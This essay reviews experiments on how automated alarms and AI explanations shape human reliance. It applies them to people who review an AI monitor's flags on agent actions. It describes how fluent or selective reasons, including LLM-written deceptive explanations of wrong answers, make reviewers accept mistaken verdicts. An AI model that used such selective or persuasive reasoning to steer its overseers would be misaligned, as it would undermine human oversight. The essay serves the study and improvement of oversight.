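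Dismissing flags unexamined reduces the reviewer's ability to tell harmful actions from harmless ones as much as endorsing them does, but it leads to different mistakes. If the reviewer in the model overrides half the flags unexamined and judges the rest independently, the gap between the confirmation rates for true and false flags is again 32.5 points. The reviewer now confirms only about 20 false flags but lets through about 52 of the 90 harmful actions, compared with about 7 for a reviewer who endorses half the flags.

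*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) found that false alarms made people slower and more suspicious, but not dismissive. In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range. Some had no help, and the others had an aid that announced these failures. One version never erred, another caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms, and a third missed 32 of the 40 failures but raised no false alarms. The students knew in advance which kind of error their aid tended to make.

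Students whose aid raised false alarms accepted 93% of the true alarms and 35% of the false ones. They took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues interpret the delay as a sign that the students checked the gauge before agreeing. Even so, these students distinguished failures from normal readings less well than students without any aid.

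The students whose aid missed failures, by contrast, quickly accepted every true alarm but did not trust the aid's silence, and they caught 95% of the failures it missed. An aid prone to false alarms made students slower to act on its alarms. These students also steered worse while the aid was silent, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. A monitor that raises many false flags might also make reviewers more suspicious when it clears an action.

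Each group had only about eight students. The gauge always showed the answer, and after each trial the screen showed the students whether they had been right. Someone reviewing an AI agent's actions may have to search for the deciding fact and may never learn the outcome, so they have fewer chances to discover that the monitor often raises false alarms.

Results from other tasks are mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which false alarms made drivers less compliant, and others in which the false-alarm rate made little difference to how often drivers complied. In the paper's second experiment, participants ignored the warnings whether or not they were reliable. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, found something closer to endorsement. Throughout the experiment, students kept responding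 to warnings that carried no valid information, and they found these hardest to ignore when the display merged them with the evidence. By analogy, reviewers might find a flag harder to ignore if it is printed inside the transcript, beside the suspicious line, than if it appears in a separate box.

People can also rely too little on a good system. Douer and Meyer had 60 students sort rectangles into long and short ones with the help of a red or green indicator. Students who were poor at the task but had an accurate indicator should have relied on it for nearly everything, keeping only a 12% share in the decisions. Their actual share was 46%, and they did worse than if they had just copied the indicator. The alarms in this research were lights, sounds and single words, so it doesn't show whether a written reason makes people more inclined to follow a monitor with a poor record.

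### Measuring endorsement

The easiest figure to collect is the agreement rate, the share of verdicts that reviewers confirm. In the model, a reviewer who adopts 90% of the verdicts without examining them confirms 94% of the flags. A skilled reviewer who examines every case might confirm 98% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones. With a better monitor, whose flags are right 95% of the time, this reviewer would also confirm 94% of the flags, but would catch 90% of the false ones, compared with 8% for the reviewer who defers. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, also point out that agreement does not distinguish people who rely on an AI from people who reached the same answer themselves.

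Measuring agreement on flags separately from agreement on clears helps a little, since a single total would hide the difference. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) does this for blood clots in the lung, reporting how often radiologists reject the AI's positive findings and how often they reject its negative ones. It lists automation bias as one possible explanation for how disagreement changed over time, but a falling rate could also mean that the radiologists had learned where the AI was reliable.

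Another approach is to record reviewers' judgements before and after they see the monitor's verdict. The switch fraction is how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's. For answers on a scale, the weight of advice is how far a person moves towards the advice, divided by the distance between the advice and their first answer. A reviewer who puts the probability of harm at 10%, sees a monitor's estimate of 90% and moves to 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. These measures isolate the influence of the advice but don't show whether the change was a mistake. They also require reviewers to form a view first, which may prevent the endorsement the experimenter wants to measure.

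To measure overreliance, an experimenter needs cases where the monitor's verdict is wrong and a comparison with people who judge the same cases unaided. In the model, a reviewer who adopts half the verdicts confirms 60% of the false flags and an independent reviewer confirms 20%, so the monitor's effect is 40 percentage points. Without the baseline, the experimenter would blame the monitor for mistakes that people make anyway. The 35% of false alarms that Dixon's students accepted therefore doesn't measure overreliance, since students without an aid would also have misread the gauge sometimes. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* includes the comparison. People searching for cancers raised more false alarms when the computer marked the wrong place than when it gave no prompt.

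Measuring underreliance requires the same comparison on cases where the verdict is right. In the model, an independent reviewer overrides 15% of the true flags, and a reviewer who has begun to dismiss flags will override more. If an experiment included only wrong verdicts, the reviewer who dismisses flags would get an excellent score.

In ordinary use, wrong verdicts may be rare and nobody may know which ones they are, so experimenters attach wrong verdicts to cases whose correct answers they know. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and others in which 12 of 40 mammograms carried a deliberately wrong AI rating and even very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell sharply. An organisation could test its own reviewers this way. Among 20 deliberately false flags, the independent reviewer in the model would confirm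 about 4, and a reviewer who adopts half of the monitor's verdicts would confirm about 12.

Reviewers would learn to distrust the monitor if an organisation planted too many errors, and they would look more careful than they are if the errors were obvious. The organisation would also have to plant cases where the monitor wrongly clears an action, since a reviewer who judges flagged actions well may still approve cleared ones without checking them.

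Ibrahim and colleagues also recommend tracking how people verify an AI's output, which would help an organisation distinguish reviewers who never checked the output from those who checked it and were misled.

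## Experiments that add an explanation to AI advice

In a common type of experiment, people make decisions with advice from an AI, and only some of them see an explanation of it. Everyone sees the same cases and advice, so if one group accepts the advice more often, the explanation is the likely cause. Researchers still have to report results for right and wrong advice separately, because overall accuracy can mislead.

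Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability a. An explanation raises the share of right advice that people accept by r percentage points, and the share of wrong advice by w points. Their accuracy then changes by

a × r − (1 − a) × w.

If the AI is right 87% of the time and the explanation makes people accept its advice 10 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong, their accuracy rises by 7.4 points. But they are no better at noticing the AI's mistakes, and they would be even more accurate if they copied every answer.

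In many of the early studies, explanations could have raised people's accuracy just by making them follow the AI more often, because the AI was more accurate than they were. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) lists results from earlier studies, and in every one the AI alone did better than the people it was helping. In Lai and Tan's study, which asked people to pick out fake hotel reviews, people working alone got 51.1% right, the AI got 87.0%, and people with the AI's help got 74.6%.

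### An AI no better than the people it advised

Bansal and colleagues removed this advantage by choosing cases on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. In two of their three tasks, online workers judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was mostly positive or negative. In preliminary tests, unaided people got 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews right. The AI got 84% of each right. The third task was 20 multiple-choice logic questions from a preparation book for the American law school admission test. The AI answered 65% of these correctly, and unaided people answered 67% correctly.

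About 100 people took part in each condition. Some worked alone, while others saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. The remaining groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI's answer. For the logic questions, the researchers found no automatic method that gave sensible explanations, so one of them wrote the explanations by hand. For correct answers, this researcher shortened the book's explanation to one or two sentences. For wrong answers, the researcher wrote a supporting argument in the same tone and of similar length. Participants who received wrong advice on a logic question therefore read a short, fluent argument for it, as a reviewer might when a monitor gives a reason for a false flag.

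The workers had good reasons to be careful. For the reviews, they earned five cents for each correct answer and a bonus if they got more than 90% right. They could not reach 90% by copying the AI, which was right 84% of the time. They also learned after every answer whether it was correct.

The AI's help improved accuracy on all three tasks, but adding explanations did not significantly improve it further. On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right, those who saw the recommendation and confidence got 89%, and those who also saw the highlighted words got 88%. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the advice was right but less accurate on the beer reviews and the logic questions when it was wrong, so overall accuracy changed little. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was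 correct.

The formula above suggests that explanations raised acceptance of wrong advice more than acceptance of right advice. Because the AI was right 84% of the time, an equal rise in both would have improved accuracy. For the two effects to cancel out, acceptance of wrong advice must have risen about five times as much, in percentage points. This is plausible because people probably accepted most of the right advice on the reviews even without an explanation, which left little room for an increase.

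The AI was wrong about only eight of the 50 reviews in each set and seven of the 20 logic questions, so the results on wrong advice may depend on those particular cases. The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw an explanation of its answer did 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most participants could spot these mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that they relied on the AI less after seeing a few obvious errors.

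In a preliminary test with the beer reviews, wrong advice did less harm when the words in favour of the opposite answer were also highlighted. This fits the idea that the highlighting misled people because a stated reason directs attention towards some of the evidence and away from the rest. For example, one review in the main study opened with praise and ended negatively, and the AI wrongly called it positive. A participant who saw only the praise highlighted could easily have stopped reading there.

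On the logic questions, 45% of participants who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence rated its help as useful, compared with 63% of those who saw written arguments for the AI's answer, along with arguments for the runner-up when the AI was unsure. The accuracy of the two groups was not significantly different. Reviewers might therefore tell a company that a monitor's reasons are helpful even if the reasons don't improve their decisions.

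### Explanations without information

Lai and Tan also tested whether an explanation has to be relevant. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2019), some participants saw the AI's verdict on a hotel review with randomly chosen words highlighted. They followed the AI more often than participants who saw only the verdict, although the highlighting had nothing to do with how the AI reached its verdict.

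Eiband and colleagues adapted the copying-machine experiment to AI the same year, in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They had 30 people use a prototype app that recommended meals. One group saw no explanation, another saw a real one and a third saw an empty one with no information. People who saw the empty explanations reported about as much trust as those who saw the real ones. The groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a difference. It also measured reported trust in the app, not whether people accepted bad recommendations.

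*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) also separates how good an explanation sounds from how much it helps. It tested well-written explanations of forecasts on five tasks and suggests that a coherent narrative may reassure people without helping them notice that the model has failed. But the judges were language models, so the tests can't show how people would react.

Lai and Tan's experiment with random highlights is the better evidence that empty reasons affect people's decisions, because it measured what people did. But the participants were barely better than chance on their own and had good reason to follow an AI that was right 87% of the time. A reviewer who can open the log file and compare the keys with the setup guide is better able to judge without relying on the AI.

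### Reasons written by language models

A monitor usually writes a sentence or two that sounds like a colleague's opinion, which highlighted words represent poorly. Kim and colleagues tested explanations of this kind in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). In a preregistered experiment, 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a language model's responses, some of which were wrong. People relied more on responses that included an explanation, whether or not the responses were correct. They relied less on incorrect responses when these came with sources or when the explanations contradicted themselves.

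*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied how persuasive the explanations were in a large experiment on classification tasks. Neither persuasive nor unpersuasive narratives made people meaningfully more accurate than showing them the AI's prediction alone. In exploratory analyses, the more persuasive narratives also appeared to slow people down and make them worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones, but these results need to be confirmed in another experiment. If they hold, a persuasive reason makes reviewers less able to tell when the AI is right, as well as more inclined to agree with it.

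People struggle partly because language models can argue well for wrong answers. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024), researchers asked models to explain incorrect answers. The models often reframed the question or mentioned only the details that supported the answer, which made the wrong answers more convincing to both people and other language models. "Temporary build files" would be a selective detail of this sort, because it describes the folder's name accurately but omits the service that now depends on the folder's contents.

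Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* that explanations designed to deceive changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest explanations did. Monitors aren't normally designed to deceive, so we can infer little about ordinary review from the size of this effect. But the result is evidence against the hope that honest reasons will persuade people more because they are true.

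A monitor can also flag the right action for the wrong reason. Spitzer and colleagues tested the equivalent for AI advice in *Don't be Fooled*, an experiment with 160 people. When correct advice came with an incorrect explanation, people learned faulty reasoning from it and later did worse at the task without the AI's help. Suppose that a monitor rightly flags a log upload but wrongly identifies two harmless strings as keys, when the real problem is a list of customers' addresses further down. The reviewer confirms the flag, and an experiment that scored only this decision would count it as a success. The developer then deletes the two strings and tries again, and the reviewer, who is now looking for keys, lets the addresses through.

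### The 228 evaluators

The experiment that most resembles a reviewer's job took place at MIT Solve, a programme that funds ventures with a social purpose. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) asked 228 people to decide which of 48 real proposals for improving access to health care should go on to the next round. Seventy-two were MIT Solve staff, reviewers or affiliates, and the other 156 were non-experts, mostly business undergraduates.

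GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, had assessed each proposal against five criteria, three that the researchers considered objective and two that were matters of opinion. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: alone, with the AI's pass or fail recommendations, or with the recommendations and a written rationale of around 200 words for each criterion. Screeners always had the full proposal, but they had two and a half minutes on a timer to decide. The five rationales came to about 1,000 words, and few people could read them and compare them with the proposal in that time.

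The share of decisions that matched the AI's recommendation depended on what the AI had recommended:

| AI's recommendation | Screener alone | Recommendation only | Recommendation with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on an objective criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on a subjective criterion | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |

The recommendation alone raised agreement by 19 percentage points, and the rationale added only two more. This is roughly what one would expect whether people anchor on the recommendation or sensibly treat it as evidence. The rationale made a clear difference only when the AI rejected a proposal on a matter of opinion, where it added about 12 points. Experts and non-experts responded to these rejections in much the same way.

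Lane and colleagues also recorded most of the screeners' mouse clicks. When the AI rejected a proposal on objective grounds and gave a rationale, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it. The researchers interpret this as a sign of closer scrutiny. But they didn't assign screeners to click more or less, so those who already disagreed with the AI may have looked harder for material to support their view.

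More agreement with the AI does not necessarily make decisions worse. The correct decisions on these proposals are not known, so the researchers could judge screeners' choices only against the opinions of outside experts. By that standard, screeners who saw only the recommendation chose better proposals than those who worked alone or those who also read the rationale. A later conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, reports that both kinds of AI help led to better decisions than screening alone, but that adding rationales brought no further improvement.

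The most recent version apparently makes a stronger claim. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that it found rationales led people to reject substantially more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The researchers attribute this to people reading the persuasive text instead of checking the proposal themselves. Wright calls all 228 participants experienced evaluators, which does not match the earlier description of the sample, and a press report is not enough to judge how robust the finding is. If the finding is correct, it is the result that matters most for false flags, because it means the rationale made people accept mistaken rejections they would otherwise have overruled.

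### Experiments where explanations helped or made no difference

Explanations don't always increase overreliance. The best evidence comes from maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which tested their theory that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. In five studies with a total of 731 people, participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong.

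When the maze was easy, people accepted the AI's wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation, as in earlier research. When it was harder, people who saw an explanation accepted fewer wrong answers than those who saw only the AI's prediction. In two of the studies that varied how hard the explanations were to understand, easier explanations reduced overreliance more. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for being right. In the last study, they put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand or that accompanied a hard task.

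Mazes suit explanations unusually well because checking a route the AI has drawn takes much less effort than finding one. If the route runs through a wall, the explanation is wrong. Few decisions in hiring, medicine or software can be checked as easily and conclusively.

In other experiments, explanations had little effect in either direction. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021), Alufaisan and colleagues gave people real data about criminal defendants or workers and asked them to predict who would reoffend or who earned a high income. Seeing an AI's prediction generally made people more accurate, but adding an explanation brought no clear further benefit. People could tell to some extent when the AI was wrong, and the explanation did not significantly change this ability. Taken at face value, this contradicts the claim that explanations make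 people accept more wrong advice.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without help, they were right 73% of the time. A standard AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it also highlighted the areas of the chest X-ray that had influenced its prediction.

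The researchers then gave the clinicians predictions from deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in older patients. These predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without an explanation and by 9.1 points with one, but this small difference could be due to chance. The highlighted areas sometimes had no medical connection with the diagnosis, which could have revealed the bias, but most clinicians evidently did not use them to detect it.

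A more recent study in *Nature Medicine*, as reported by DHInsights (2026), gave primary care physicians and laypeople different kinds of AI help in judging pictures of skin lesions, including explanations written by a language model. DHInsights concludes that explanations may do more harm than good in some situations. This doesn't really contradict Jabbour and colleagues, whose explanations were highlighted X-rays rather than written medical arguments.

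An explanation can also make people less willing to follow the AI. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants acted as lenders and saw an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. When an explanation revealed that the AI penalised borrowers for being female or not white, participants were more likely to override its recommendation. Following the recommendation would have made the most profit, so they were objecting to the grounds for it rather than correcting a wrong prediction. When their own pay depended on the borrowers repaying, participants asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations, apparently because they preferred not to know.

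Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, find little average benefit from explanations. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) covered 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, and whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference. A smaller meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues (2022) similarly found that people who saw explanations did no better than people who saw only the AI's predictions.

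These averages measure performance, not how often people accepted the advice. They are evidence against the view that explanations generally improve decisions, but they don't show that explanations have no effect. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, people given explanations did better when the advice was right and worse when it was wrong, so overall accuracy barely changed. A meta-analysis of overall accuracy would show no effect.

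### Reasons that make checking easier

These experiments seem to disagree largely because they differed in what people could do with the explanation. People can test an answer by following a route through a maze or opening a source, and a contradiction gives them reason to doubt the answer without further research. Chan's lenders could compare the AI's reasons with their own idea of a fair decision. The arguments for the logic questions and the rationales for the health proposals gave reasons for the AI's answer, but people had to do most of the original task to find out whether those reasons were good.

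Two results complicate this account. The highlighted words in the beer reviews were easy to check, since the whole review was on the screen, but they still misled people. They marked the evidence for the AI's answer, so a person could confirm that the praise was there without learning anything about the negative ending. An explanation therefore has to make it easier to discover that the answer is wrong, not only to confirm that the explanation is accurate. On the X-rays, the highlighted areas contained signs of the models' bias, but to notice them a clinician had to know what to look for and consider that the model might be at fault.

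The account also relies partly on hindsight. Only the maze studies were designed to vary how easily people could use an explanation to check the answer. In the other experiments, one can always decide afterwards that an unhelpful explanation must have been hard to check. The tasks also differed in other ways, including their difficulty and whether people learned from their mistakes. The maze studies are the strongest support because the researchers changed the effort of checking and kept the rest of the task the same.

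A few words can determine whether a reviewer is able to check a monitor's reason. If the monitor clears the deletion of "build_tmp" because the folder holds "temporary build files", the reviewer can see that the name fits but has no obvious next step. If the reason is "no service has used this folder in the past month", the reviewer can look up when the files were last opened. They would find that the customer-facing service uses the folder every day, so the monitor was wrong to clear the deletion. Both reasons are wrong, and the more specific one may even sound more convincing to somebody who doesn't check it, but the reviewer can disprove it in a minute.

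### From advice to a monitor's verdict

For most participants in these experiments, the review, logic question or proposal on the screen contained everything they needed, even without the AI's explanation. A reviewer of an agent's action often has to look elsewhere for the deciding fact, so a plausible reason saves more work and might discourage more checking. But the monitor may not have had access to that fact either, and a reviewer who finds it can be certain that the monitor was wrong. Someone who disagrees with an AI about a beer review has only their own reading to set against the AI's.

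Reviewers also receive less feedback and may never learn how a case turned out. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every review whether they had been right, which may be how the people with the book reviews learned to distrust the AI. It is therefore worrying that explanations made wrong advice more harmful with the beer reviews and logic questions, despite constant feedback.

Some verdicts may have no right answer. Whether a string is a working access key is a matter of fact, but whether an agent did more than the user wanted is often a matter of judgement, and the reviewer may be unable to ask the user. The screeners at MIT Solve were most open to a written rationale on questions of opinion. If reviewers behave similarly, the monitor's reasons will influence them most on flags for overstepping the user's request, where it is also hardest to show that the monitor was wrong. This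 is an inference from how people screened health care proposals, and the screeners had much less time than some reviewers do.

The effect of accepting more advice also depends on how often the advice is right. In the earlier model with invented numbers, only 90 of the 288 flags are true. If stated reasons raised the reviewer's confirmation rate by five percentage points for true and false flags alike, the reviewer would stop between four and five more harmful actions and block about ten more harmless ones. The same effect that made people more accurate when the AI was right 87% of the time would make this reviewer less accurate, though it could still be worthwhile if letting a harmful action through is much worse than blocking a harmless one. All but ten of the model's 9,712 clears are correct, so accepting clears more readily would hardly change the reviewer's overall accuracy, but the extra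 mistakes would all be harmful actions that the reviewer let through.

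## Experiments in which people check AI output with an AI reviewer's reasons

In most of the experiments above, an AI helped people answer a question, such as whether a book review was positive. Other experiments are closer to reviewing a monitor's verdicts, because people check a sentence, summary or program that an AI wrote while seeing a second AI's assessment of it.

### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

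The closest match to a reviewer's work is a set of fact-checking experiments at Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people recruited online judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to users. In a typical case, a user asks why some lakes are green, and the rater checks the chatbot's statement that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers had already rated every sentence, and their majority view counted as the right answer.

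The AI reviewer was a Gemini model trained to check facts in steps. It split the sentence into claims, searched the web and picked out word-for-word quotes as evidence. It then explained whether the evidence supported each claim, and judged each claim and the whole sentence. For a sentence about vitamin C in strawberries, its reasoning might be that adults need 40 milligrams a day and that 100 grams of strawberries contain 58.8 milligrams. This is much more detailed than a monitor's reason such as "would leak credentials", and a rater can check it by opening the linked pages.

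Over all the sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and unaided people 75.1%. Jain and colleagues then focused on the sentences where people did better than the AI. They ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often the usable answers agreed. On the 280 sentences with a confidence of 62% or less, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time. Unaided people were right on 67.3% of these sentences according to the paper's appendix and 69.3% according to a chart caption, and the lower figure fits the paper's other results. A company might similarly send human reviewers the monitor verdicts with the lowest confidence.

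Ten groups of about 72 people each rated sentences under different conditions. One group had no help. Another saw only the AI's search results, and a third also saw the selected quotes. Two groups saw the overall judgement, one with the AI's confidence and one without. Two more saw nearly everything, including the evidence, reasoning and judgements, and one of these also saw the confidence. Another two saw parts of the output without any judgement. The last group saw two complete outputs side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. Everyone could also do their own research online.

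People who saw the evidence, reasoning and judgements were right 86% of the time when the AI's judgement was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided people. They did significantly worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong. Unaided people were right 61.5% of the time in those cases. Jain and colleagues don't state the other group's percentage in their text, but their other figures imply that it was about 45%. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy with the display was 69.8%, which was not reliably better than without help.

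These raters saw several warnings on screen that the AI's output could be misleading, and every judgement was marked as possibly incorrect. The group that also saw the AI's confidence would have seen a low figure for all these sentences, but still relied too much on wrong judgements. The raters don't seem to have rushed, since every kind of help made them take longer over each sentence, although they may have spent the extra time reading the AI's output instead of checking it.

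People did better with the search results and quotes alone. They were right 79.3% of the time when the AI was right, and 64.0% of the time when it was wrong, about the same as without help. The opposed arguments had little effect. People who read them made no more mistakes when the AI was wrong, but they were no more accurate when it was right, and their overall accuracy of 64.9% was the lowest of all. Jain and colleagues note that they had not trained the model to argue both sides, and that this display contained twice as much text as the next longest, so people may have stopped reading it.

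### Whether the reasons did the harm

When the AI was wrong, people who saw only the overall judgement did not do significantly worse than unaided people. This doesn't show that the judgement alone is safe or that the reasons cause the harm, because a significant result for one display and a non-significant result for another don't show that the two displays differ. The researchers don't report a direct comparison of the displays for the sentences on which the AI was wrong.

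The paper's regression results allow a rough comparison of the displays. Each display has a coefficient for how much it changed people's chances of being right when the AI was wrong (strictly, the change in the log odds of a right answer). Zero means no change, and a more negative number means more harm. The coefficient was −0.768 for the evidence, reasoning and judgements, and −0.356 for the judgement with the AI's confidence. For the judgement alone, the paper gives only a range that covers several displays, from −0.343 to −0.172.

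Showing the judgement with confidence had a statistically significant harmful effect and showing the judgement alone did not, but their coefficients might be nearly equal, at −0.356 and −0.343. With those coefficients, people would be right about 53% of the time with either display. The data therefore give no good reason to think that adding the confidence figure made the judgement more harmful.

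The evidence against showing the reasons is stronger. People probably accepted more wrong judgements when they saw the AI's reasoning along with its judgement. The coefficient for that display is at least 0.425 lower than the coefficient for the judgement alone. If the groups were about equally large and equally varied, the standard error of this difference is about 0.18, so the difference is at least 2.4 standard errors, above the usual threshold of two. However, the calculation depends on that assumption, and this is one comparison among many possible ones.

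The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the reasoning, because the fuller display added evidence and a separate judgement on each claim. A rater might therefore read the word "accurate" three times instead of once. A monitor's short reason would not normally come with these extra verdicts.

Showing the judgement alone may also have done some harm. Its coefficient was negative, as were those of the two displays that left out the judgement but showed more than search results and quotes. At least one of these two included the reasoning. If the judgement and the reasoning each had an effect within the reported range, their effects would add up to between −0.34 and −0.69, not far from the −0.77 for the display that combined them. The results are therefore consistent with the judgement misleading people somewhat and the reasoning misleading them further.

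Jain and colleagues note that they sorted the sentences by whether the AI's final judgement was right, although a wrong judgement can come with sound evidence. Similarly, a monitor could correctly quote the two lines in the log file that look like keys and still be wrong to flag the upload. This may be why the quotes alone did no measurable harm, since people could draw a better conclusion from good evidence than the AI did. Quotes that supported only the wrong conclusion might have misled them more.

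The finding of no harm is uncertain because, with groups of this size, the results can't rule out that the evidence lowered accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was wrong. Overall, people got 73.3% of answers right with the evidence display and 69.8% with the one that included the reasoning and judgements, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The results also depend on which sentences were selected. A person who copied every AI judgement on the 280 sentences would be right 60.5% of the time, less often than unaided people were. Copying the AI would be a good strategy on the full set, where people with its help did beat unaided people in a later round. The 280 sentences also leave out the AI's confident mistakes, which may come with more consistent reasoning and be harder to notice. The mistaken clearance for deleting "build_tmp" could easily be a confident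 mistake, since the folder's name suggests only one answer.

Jain and colleagues divided their results by whether the AI was right. They didn't separate its judgements that a sentence was inaccurate, which resemble flags, from its judgements that a sentence was accurate, which resemble decisions not to flag. Their figures therefore don't show whether reasons make people accept false flags more readily than mistaken decisions not to flag.

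### Bonuses and practice

Paying people for accuracy did not solve the problem. Further groups of raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% of their answers right. When the AI was wrong, unaided raters offered the bonus were right 67.1% of the time, compared with 61.4% without the offer. But raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and judgements still did much worse than unaided raters when both groups could earn the bonus. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, by contrast, higher rewards made people accept fewer wrong answers, perhaps because a wrong route is easy to check.

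Practice changed the results more. Jain and colleagues later reran some of the conditions with the same pool of raters, who by then had more experience of this and similar tasks. Unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. The evidence display no longer made a significant difference, and the full display with reasoning, judgements and confidence lowered accuracy to 70.0%. The fall was smaller and no longer significant when the display left out confidence, but again this doesn't prove that showing confidence lowered accuracy.

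Practice may not fully explain the improvement, because the researchers did not randomly assign raters to gain experience, and weaker raters may have dropped out. Either way, better raters had more accuracy to lose by moving towards an AI that was right only 60.5% of the time. Professional reviewers probably resemble these raters more than the beginners, so a monitor's reasons could help reviewers when they are new but hinder them once they have experience.

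In this later round, the AI alone judged 87.7% of all the sentences correctly. When the AI decided the cases where it was confident and a majority vote of unaided people decided the rest, accuracy rose to 90.3%. When the people saw the full display, accuracy rose to only 88.9%. Showing them the AI's reasoning, judgements and confidence removed about half of the gain from human review, a small difference of 1.4 percentage points. In the earlier round, the same division of work had reached 89.3% accuracy with unaided people and 91.3% with people who saw only the evidence.

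### Convincing explanations of wrong verdicts

An earlier experiment shows more clearly what people do with a wrong explanation. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 online workers to judge whether claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims, based on Wikipedia articles, to fool readers. An early version of ChatGPT, working from Wikipedia passages, gave a verdict on each claim with a short explanation, and its verdicts were right 78% of the time. Unlike the raters at Google DeepMind, these workers checked claims written by people, but the AI still acted as a reviewer.

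The experiment had five groups of 16 people. People who saw the explanation judged 74% of the claims correctly, compared with 59% for people who had no help. A third group, who read ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia, did about as well at 73%, but took two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for people who saw the explanation.

When ChatGPT was wrong, however, people who saw its explanation were right only 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing and worse than the 49% accuracy of people without help. People who saw explanations spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on those with right ones. When asked how they had decided, they often said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the subject and trusted ChatGPT. The most common way they caught its mistakes was by noticing that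 the explanation contradicted itself. In one explanation, ChatGPT called a claim about a man's death and burial false, then gave details that confirmed it. A monitor whose reasons are always consistent would give reviewers fewer clues of this kind.

Another group read two explanations of each claim, one for it and one against it. They were right 56% of the time on claims that ChatGPT had got wrong, but only 73% of the time on claims it had got right, compared with 87% on the latter for people who saw a single explanation. ChatGPT could support false claims with invented facts. One claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. The explanation in favour repeated this, the one against ranked him fifth, and some readers believed the wrong one.

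No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without an explanation, so some or all of the harm could come from the word "false" at the start of the text rather than from the reasons.

The workers in the experiment by Si and colleagues answered true or false. The raters at Google DeepMind had more options, such as "disputed" and "unsupported", but the researchers reduced these to accurate or inaccurate for their analysis. With only two possible answers, a person who is wrong when the AI is wrong has usually given the same answer as the AI. The exceptions are raters who said they couldn't assess a sentence, whose answers the researchers counted as wrong. This makes it possible to estimate how often people agreed with right verdicts and how often they agreed with wrong ones. The difference between these rates shows how well people told right verdicts from wrong ones, as in the earlier numerical model. Where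 the screen showed no verdict, "agreed" means only that people reached the AI's answer themselves.

| What people saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues: no help | 71.3% | 38.5% | 33 |
| Jain and colleagues: search results and quotes | 79.3% | 36.0% | 43 |
| Jain and colleagues: evidence, reasoning and judgements | 86% | about 55% | about 31 |
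| Si and colleagues: no help | 61% | 51% | 10 |
| Si and colleagues: passages | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| Si and colleagues: explanation | 87% | 65% | 22 |
| Si and colleagues: passages and explanation | 87% | 57% | 30 |
| Si and colleagues: opposed explanations | 73% | 44% | 29 |

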